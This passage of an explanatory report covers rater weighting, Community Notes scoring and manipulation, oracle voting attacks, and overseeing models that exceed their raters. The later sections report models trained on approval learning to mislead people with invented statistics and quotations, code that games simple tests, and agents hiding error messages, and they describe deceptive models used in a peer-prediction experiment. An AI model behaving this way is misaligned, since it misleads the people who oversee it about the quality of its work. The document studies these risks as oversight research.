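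Starting every rater at zero influence makes fake accounts harmless until they have done some useful work, but it wastes the work of honest newcomers. If newcomers need 15 good answers to reach full influence, as in the earlier influence limiter example, and typically leave after 30, the developer mostly ignores half of the work it pays for.

Identity checks make each extra account cost money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people try to buy and sell accounts for AI-training work, including on Scale AI's platform Outlier. If a verified account costs 50 dollars, the 21 accounts needed to reverse a 60 to 40 vote cost about 1,000 dollars, which a company may be happy to pay for a favourable judgment of its product. Identity checks also exclude people without the right documents.

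Related internet addresses are a warning sign that is easier to check. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related addresses, while none of those on Prolific did. However, honest people in the same office or university may also share a network. Fake accounts also make it harder to check groups against trusted ratings. If they double the size of the crowd, they halve the reliable share, and Steinhardt and colleagues' formula then requires eight times as many ratings from each rater.

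The table compares how well the methods resist raters who misreport throughout. A group can do more damage under any method that relies on past records if it reports honestly until one important question and then misreports.

| Method | One liar | Colluding minority | Colluding majority | Fake accounts | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes or median | Strong | Medium: can tip close votes | None | None | Weak |
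| Dawid-Skene weights | Strong | Weak if members copy one another | None | None | Weak |
| Weights from gold questions or audits | Strong | Strong | Medium: needs some accurate honest raters | Medium: some pass by luck | Weak if the AI passes the tests |
| Weighted-Score Update | Strong | Strong | Medium: takes time to correct | Weak if newcomers get a free share | Medium: copies share mistakes |
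| Influence limiter | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong up to a planned number | Strong: repeating a prediction earns nothing |
| Peer prediction on one question | Medium: lying costs pay | Weak | None | None | None |
| Peer prediction across many tasks | Strong, except determinant scoring | Weak above about a quarter of raters | None | None | None |
| Agreement adjusted for AI labels | Strong | Weak | None | None | Strong if the organiser uses the same model |
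| Groups checked against trusted ratings | Strong | Strong | Strong with enough ratings | Medium: each rater must do more | Medium: the trusted judge must spot the AI's mistakes |

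## Weighted raters in public use: Community Notes and token-voting oracles

Two large public systems combine people's judgments while outsiders try to change the result. Community Notes, on the social network X, decides which corrections to attach to misleading posts, and token-voting oracles decide who has won a bet. Both rely on agreement because neither checks its raters against known answers. Community Notes looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, while the oracles count votes in proportion to the money behind them.

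### How Community Notes picks a note

X began Community Notes as a pilot in January 2021. A volunteer writes a short note that adds context to a post, and other volunteers rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since started similar programs. X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can test the algorithm.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the core formula. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

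$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's own term. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm finds the positions that best explain who agrees with whom, without any preset meaning for the scale, and these positions mostly turn out to reflect politics.

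The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on the i terms than on the f terms, so viewpoint accounts for the ratings where it can, and i_n reflects only what is left. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the raters' positions are already known, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope of the line is f_n. Its height at the neutral point, minus the general level, is i_n. Suppose that the general level is 0.2, that no rater is unusually lenient, and that every rater sits at either −0.5 or +0.5. Ignoring the penalties, two notes with ten ratings each might score as follows:

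| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from raters at −0.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from raters at +0.5 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint of the note, f_n | −1 | 0 |
| The note's own term, i_n | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

A majority vote would treat these notes identically. For note A, the line falls from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, so its height in the middle is 0.5. Subtracting the general level leaves 0.3, and more support from the same side would not change this result.

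The penalty on i_n works like a few imaginary ratings that pull the note's term towards zero. If it were equivalent to four such ratings, note B's term would be 0.43 after ten ratings and 0.33 after five in the same proportions. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

Agreement across viewpoints does not show that a note is true. A note repeating the earlier false claim about drug interactions, which four in five raters believe, would get the same score as note B if raters on both sides of politics believed it equally often. A developer could therefore use this method to find answers on contested topics that both sides accept, but not to check whether a drug dose is correct.

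### How raters gain and lose influence

The algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and the second counts only raters with good enough records. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, a rater's record is

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is how many of those matched the note's final status, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes that the rater called helpful. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status of Helpful or Not Helpful. Raters therefore earn nothing by repeating a known result, as with the influence limiter.

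To count in the second round, a rater needs at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. Someone with 20 valid ratings, 15 of which matched, scores 0.75 and counts in full. If that person also rated one abusive note helpful, their score would drop to 0.25, and they would need 25 matching ratings in a row to get back above the cutoff. Raters who write notes must also produce at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one.

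This record measures how well a rater anticipates the consensus, not how often the rater is right. A rater who expects a good note to end up as Not Helpful protects their score by rating it Not Helpful or by not rating it.

The filter also gives raters a weight of either zero or one. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that every rater who passes has equal influence once the algorithm has removed viewpoint. They propose multiplying the note's term by a number ρ for each rater, which shows how closely that rater's judgments follow the quality of notes:

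$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

A rater with a ρ of zero has no influence on a note's score. Dawid-Skene would work poorly here because a partisan who always votes with their own side is predictable and can look reliable. In this formula, the viewpoint term accounts for the partisan's votes, and ρ depends only on what that term leaves unexplained.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it matched the existing algorithm's accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings. Nobody knows the notes' true quality, so accuracy here means closeness to the score that a much larger number of ratings would produce. The method therefore gets as close to that score as the existing algorithm does, but sooner.

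### Accuracy, delay and manipulation

The notes that X shows appear to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. It also cites a study that found reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller, Baxter and their co-authors work on Community Notes, but outside researchers carried out both studies.

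However, X shows few notes and shows them late. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of the notes written up to January 2025 reached Helpful status, and that these took an average of 26 hours, by which time most posts have had most of their readers. They also cite a finding that X never showed the accurate notes written for 74% of misleading posts. Most notes fail because raters don't reach a consensus. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes, of which 88% had the status "needs more ratings" and only 4% were Not Helpful.

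Truong and colleagues' simulations suggest that sparse ratings are a large part of the problem. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40%, even when all the raters were honest.

A minority of raters can hide a good note. If two of note B's eight supporters changed their ratings to "not helpful", its term would fall to 0.4, which is not above the threshold. In the simulations, the algorithm broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down any note that deserved to appear, even without coordinating. Below that level, the filter on raters' records removed most of these raters, but above it they shifted the consensus that the filter uses as its standard, so their records looked good. The simulated raters were simpler than real ones, and X has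 added safeguards since, so the 12% is not a reliable estimate for the live system.

People have tried to change a note's status by organizing votes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached Helpful status about three hours after the post it corrected. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote the note down, and it lost its status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since notes also lose their status when ordinary raters disagree.

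Coordinated raters can also promote bad notes. Selvam and colleagues found that if X used only the core formula, fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side. After this research, X added another check that recalculates the score using only ratings that X requested, and keeps the note hidden if the two scores differ too much.

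That last check addresses a weakness that developers can avoid by assigning items to raters at random. Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, so a small group can concentrate on one note. With random assignment, a group that makes up 1% of the raters will supply about 1% of the ratings on any item.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. People still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that a year later, the number of Helpful notes per day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six dominant AI writers.

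AI writers also have to earn their influence, because X limits how many notes each one can write per day based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all the notes counted. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

X has also changed other parts of the system. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a trial of a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after critics said notes appeared too slowly. In 2026, Indicator reported that X would have human writers refine notes proposed by AI.

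These changes have made Community Notes a very large test of people judging AI output. X trained one of its note-writing models on what raters had found helpful, so the model learns to win approval, as in preference training. That could make notes clearer and better sourced, or merely more persuasive. The 97% accuracy figure doesn't show which, because it comes from a study published in 2024, before AI writers joined. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with Helpful notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but the AI may also have written its notes first.

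### Voting with money

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people bet on questions about the world, and the winners collect once someone has established the answer. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose programs cannot access outside information, so it gets answers from an outside service called an oracle. Its main oracle is UMA.

In early 2025, anyone could propose an answer to UMA by depositing 750 dollars. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Disputes go to holders of UMA's digital token, who vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

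UMA has no record of the truth apart from the vote itself, so the penalty meant for wrong answers in practice falls on voters in the minority. Suppose a voter gains one dollar by voting with the majority and loses one dollar otherwise. The voter is certain that the true answer is no, but thinks there is a 60% chance that most votes will be for yes. The voter then gains 20 cents on average by voting yes and loses 20 cents on average by voting no.

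*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains that such votes often work because the truth is the obvious answer, so each voter expects the others to give it. Schemes that reward raters for matching one another rely on the same reasoning and have the same weakness. The reasoning is also least convincing for the questions that reach a UMA vote, because their answers usually aren't obvious.

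Over time, the Weighted-Score Update shifts influence to raters who prove more accurate, while UMA's rule shifts it to voters who side with the majority, and anyone can buy more tokens. According to *SoK*, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in 2025 and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result. On those figures, the effective number of raters could be at most about 22, however many other people voted, and it would be lower if one person owned several of the large wallets.

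### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a more surprising problem in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is no, and each voter earns a reward P of ten dollars for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises eleven dollars, which is P plus an "epsilon" of one dollar, to everyone who votes yes, but only if yes loses.

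| | You vote no | You vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | $10 | $11, from the briber |
| Most others vote yes | $0 | $10 |

A voter who cares only about money does better by voting yes in both cases. So everyone votes yes, yes wins, and the briber owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the briber pays them if it fails. For example, if 40 out of 100 voters accept the offer and yes still loses, the briber owes 440 dollars.

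Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because the briber can wait for voters to reveal their votes before paying. Deposits help more. If voters in the minority also lose a 100-dollar deposit, the briber has to promise each voter more than 110 dollars and convince them that the money is available. A successful attack would still cost nothing, but fewer people could make a believable offer. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin adds that an attacker large enough to win can always exploit such systems, and that others then have a reason to go along with the attack.

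Buterin also concedes that these votes may work in practice if enough people are honest for its own sake. Large token holders also have a financial reason to be honest, since a scandal could make their tokens worth less. But that protects a bet only if they could lose more than they could gain from a false result.

### The disputed Polymarket settlements

In March 2025, people had bet about seven million dollars on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the market's probability of yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. UMA's voters settled the bet as yes. ForkLog relayed a claim that one holder cast five million tokens, about 25% of the votes, through three accounts and profited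 from the result.

According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but did not pay anyone back. The Polymarket user Tenadome, quoted in Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Tenadome wrote that the same large holders vote in every dispute, that most have links to UMA's team, and that they don't bet on Polymarket. According to Tenadome, they ignored a clarification of the bet's terms to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty.

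It is hard to tell which account is right, but 25% is not a majority, so other voters with at least as many tokens must have supported the same answer. Tenadome's defence, if correct, is more worrying for the design than the accusation, because it means the vote went wrong without a bribe or a conspiracy, through voters following the incentives the rule gave them.

In August 2025, UMA limited who could propose answers for Polymarket to an approved list. This might reduce bad proposals, but it did not change the voting weights. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes token holders as still deciding disputes in October 2026.

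The sums have grown since. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* reported on a bet over whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and bettors disagreed about whether that made it "live", so the question went to a token vote. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

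These later disputes are partly about wording. If a question doesn't define a launch, no set of weights can establish whether a trial with a few testers counts as one, and clearer questions would help more than better voters. But even when a question is clear, wealth is a poor basis for weights because it isn't evidence of a voter's judgment. Weighting by wealth also lets someone with a large bet buy influence over the result without first giving any accurate answers.

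A developer could still use the challenge step that comes before the vote. Ratings would stand unless someone put up a small deposit to challenge them, and a trusted expert would settle the challenges. At UMA's rate of disputes, the expert would review about 15 ratings in every 1,000. This depends on someone noticing the mistakes, though, so an error that all the raters miss would go unchallenged.

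## Rating models that are more capable than their raters

Errors that every rater misses become more common as models take on work that the raters could not do themselves. A rater who can't follow a proof, or who has three minutes to check a report based on 200 pages of documents, can only judge how convincing the work looks.

### Good records on easy questions

Gold questions need known answers, so they are scarce for the hardest tasks, where raters most need testing. A developer can easily write a hundred gold questions about short summaries, but would struggle to write ten about a week's work by a model that outperforms the available experts. The obvious workaround is to test raters on easier questions and assume that those who do well will also be reliable on harder ones.

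Reliability weights based on easy questions may not suit hard ones. Suppose Ann is right on 92% of easy questions but only 50% of hard ones, because she reads fast and trusts confident writing. Ben is right on 85% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If the developer calculates log-odds weights from the easy questions, Ann gets 2.44 and Ben gets 1.73, so the developer follows Ann whenever the two disagree. On hard questions, Ann is right in only 30% of those disagreements. The correct weights for hard questions would be zero for Ann and 0.85 for Ben.

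Better weights would solve that problem, but no weights can help when a wrong answer persuades every rater. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest report. If five raters each say that a false claim is at least 80% likely to be true, their weighted average will be at least 80% whatever the weights. In the example of the 100 medical answers, the developer could have given more weight to the specialist, but there may be no specialist on the hardest questions.

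### Approval without correctness

The best-known evidence that training can make this worse is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general votes about chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a couple of simple tests.

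New raters then judged the models' work from before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The models' correctness barely improved, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
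| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

If all wrong answers were equally persuasive and raters erred independently, a majority of five would have approved 44% of the wrong answers in the second row before training and 84% afterwards. A larger panel would do worse after training, because most raters then approve wrong answers.

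The usual remedies would probably not have helped. Raters used their full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not slacking. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so there was no small group of bad raters to remove. Giving confident raters more weight could have made matters worse, because on the stories raters became more likely to approve a wrong answer with complete confidence.

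The trained models invented more convincing statistics and quotations and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests raters thought of. One program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the clearer program the model had written before training passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled raters far less often.

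However, a later review of the code suggests that the set-up exaggerated the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the story questions never received the stories. The model in training received only the first few hundred words, which were not enough to work out the answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters, so it is unclear how much of the original effect would remain.

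The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, saying that developers often have to cut long texts and that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article either. In light of this defence, the experiment suggests that training mostly teaches a model to sound right when the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people.

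Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems, though those systems learned from users' reactions rather than from hired raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves mathematically that deception can result when raters see only part of what an AI does. For example, an AI agent that hides an error message looks as good to them as one that made no error.

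One experiment suggests that preference training is also a poor use of weak raters. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and people short of time. They found that improving the example answers a model learns to imitate mattered more than training it on preferences.

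### Allowing for difficulty

If raters judge some questions badly, the developer can build that into the reward model. A single reliability parameter per rater is too crude for this, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater really values. One simple way to write such an adjustment is

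$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta(x)\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)$$

where β(x) is lower for prompts that raters find harder. If one answer scores a point higher than the other, raters choose it 73% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.2. When the two scores start out equal, a label on the harder pair pushes them apart with only a fifth of the force.

The reward model then learns what people value mainly from questions raters can judge. Suppose raters pick the accurate answer on easy pairs and the longer answer on hard ones. Ordinary training would reward both accuracy and length, while the adjusted version would mostly reward accuracy. The workshop paper reports a similar result: its reward models rewarded factual correctness more than existing methods did. Reliability-Aware Preference Learning, a 2025 method, follows the same approach. According to Hosseini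 and colleagues, it estimates how reliable each judgment is and uses the estimates to weight the reward model's training.

β is hard to know. Hosseini and colleagues mention two related methods in which a rater's expertise varies with the situation. One uses expertise levels that were chosen by hand instead of estimated, and the other uses a trusted dataset to pick the best version of the trained model. For the hardest questions, a developer may not know how expert the raters are or have a trusted dataset.

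A low β helps when raters are guessing, but it can also backfire when they share a mistake, because it treats their errors as random. With β at 0.2, the formula predicts nearly even votes unless one answer is far better. If 80% of a large panel chooses a persuasive wrong answer, the score gap that best fits the votes is 6.9 points in that answer's favor, compared with 1.4 points without the adjustment.

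*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper, addresses mistakes that raters share by modelling what they wrongly believe about the AI. If a rater approves a program because they think it backs up their files, the approval is evidence that they want backups, even if the program makes none. The paper analyses when raters' values remain ambiguous even with such a model. Its proposal for building the model of raters' beliefs from the internal workings of a language model is preliminary.

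### How the trained model responds to the weights

Training favours whatever earns approval, so the raters' weights affect which flaws a model learns. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of flaw, and each of five raters independently overlooks a tenth of them. With equal votes, a flaw gets through only if at least three raters overlook it, which happens for about nine kinds. If a lucky run of answers gives one rater 60% of the weight, that rater decides every vote and 100 kinds get through, even though the effective number of raters is still 2.5.

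Weighting can also reduce the number of flaws that get past the raters, if the favoured rater is more accurate, as in the panel with one 80% rater and four 60% raters. The danger comes from giving a rater more weight than their accuracy justifies. Reducing the number of undetected flaws may also only delay the problem, because the model may need to find only one during training.

Inferring raters' weights from their agreement could make a flaw in the model worse with each round of training. As the model learns to hide the flaw from more raters, those raters agree more often. A method such as Dawid-Skene would then treat the last rater who still objects as unreliable, and the next round of training would penalize the flaw even less.

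A developer can check whether a model has learned its raters' blind spots by keeping some raters out of training. If approval rises only among the raters whose votes train the model, it has probably learned blind spots particular to them. But this check would miss blind spots that most people share. In Wen and colleagues' study, the raters who judged the models had not supplied the data for the reward models, and the trained models still fooled them.

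### Peer prediction for AI answers

When people can't judge an answer, its relationship to other models' answers may still reveal something. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate model, the scorer, to compare the answers. The scorer can be much weaker than the models it scores. The method has four steps:

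1. Each participating model writes an answer.
2. The scorer estimates how likely one model's answer is, given only the question.
3. The scorer reads a second model's answer and estimates the same probability again.
4. The second model earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability, or loses the decrease.

The organiser repeats this for every pair of models, in both directions. If A_s is the answer of the model that is earning the score, A_t is the answer that the scorer has to predict, and P_j is scorer j's estimate, the total is

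$$S_s=\sum_j\sum_t\big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

For example, if reading an answer raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, its writer earns ln 4, or 1.39. If reading it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the writer loses ln 2, or 0.69.

In a talk about the paper, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle from a 1982 American university entrance test. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, as the test's setter did, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while someone who thinks it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A well-informed answer should therefore be more useful for predicting other answers.

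Honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and scorers start with the same beliefs, and no other equilibrium pays more. If their beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that a model can gain at most ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ, as long as the numbers of participants n and scorers m satisfy

$$m,n\ \ge\ \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

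Here I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far two models' beliefs can differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. For multiple-choice questions with four options, setting I₀ and L₀ to 1, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 gives nearly 1,500 participants and as many scorers. The main training experiment used four participants and one scorer, so the theory doesn't guarantee its results.

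That experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The models had to write out their answers, and Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then took answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive, and scored them with a model of 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Finally, they used DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it recovered more than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

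The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama that had not learned to deceive. The result therefore shows that peer prediction can restore truthfulness in a model that already knows the answers, but not that it can correct mistakes all the participants make.

### When peer scores favour wrong answers

Direct AI judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the scorer. The picture is less favourable when the aim is to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

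| Parameters in the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Direct AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest scorers, wrong answers tended to earn higher peer scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable scorer can work out the answer alone and so gains little from reading other models' answers, which would explain a correlation of zero but not a negative one. They also say that a score's correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome is low even when the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But if half the answers are right and the scores follow a bell curve, perfect separation gives a correlation of 0.80, far above anything in the table.

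A wider gap in size does not always help either. In another test, the organisers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. A scorer with 7 billion parameters ranked the honest copy higher on 81% of questions when the copies had 1.5 billion parameters, but a scorer with 3 billion did so on only 44% when the copies had 7 billion. A developer would therefore have to try several scorers on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. A scorer that does well on those may still fail on harder questions.

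Results also differ greatly between subjects. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation between the two was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, since an answer that repeats a popular myth may predict other models' answers better than one that corrects it.

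Peer scores can also reward deception when it is common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. A 0.36-billion-parameter scorer still gave honest models higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three. As with colluding raters, the answers alone can't show which group is honest, so the scorer has to rely on its prior knowledge to tell them apart. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem. They are also dissatisfied with their solution for cases where one model has information that no other model has, since that model gains nothing by reporting it.

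### What could anchor the ratings

Some flaws that no rater can see at first show up later. If a model's code breaks within three months, the developer can use a proper scoring rule to reward the raters who predicted it, and the Weighted-Score Update to give them more influence. But these records show how well raters judged an older model. In Wen and colleagues' study, one round of training made the model much better at fooling raters. Weights earned before such training could be badly out of date afterwards, so a developer who releases new models every few months should give old outcomes less influence.

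Expert audits provide an answer sooner, and the expert may only need more time than the raters have. Three to five people without a time limit provided the correct answers to the story questions, while raters with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the models learned to mislead them. Audits can be used to weight each rater by accuracy, or to provide the few trusted ratings for the method that compares groups of raters. If twenty trusted ratings are enough, as in the earlier example, and each takes an expert two days, the audits take 40 days of work regardless of the number of raters. One expert may not be enough, since even careful experts often disagree.

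Raters can also use AI to find errors they would otherwise miss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and language models built preference data together, reports that the models were more reliable than human raters on mathematics and programming. A developer should then use gold questions to test each rater together with their AI assistant, because their joint accuracy is what matters. Raters should have different assistants where possible, so that they don't all inherit the same mistakes. The method that adjusts agreement for AI labels would also help, because it rewards raters for what they add to the assistant's answer. But Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have rarely tested AI assistance on errors that look convincing.

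The remaining option is to break a task into parts that people can check. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and raters judge each step correctly about 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. One rater judges all 20 steps correctly only 12% of the time, but a majority of five does so 84% of the time. Narrow questions also suit the Dawid-Skene method and gold questions. However, the whole can be misleading even when every part is correct, as when a medical report leaves out a dangerous side effect. Someone other than the model under review should therefore decide how to divide the task, and at least some raters should look for what is missing.
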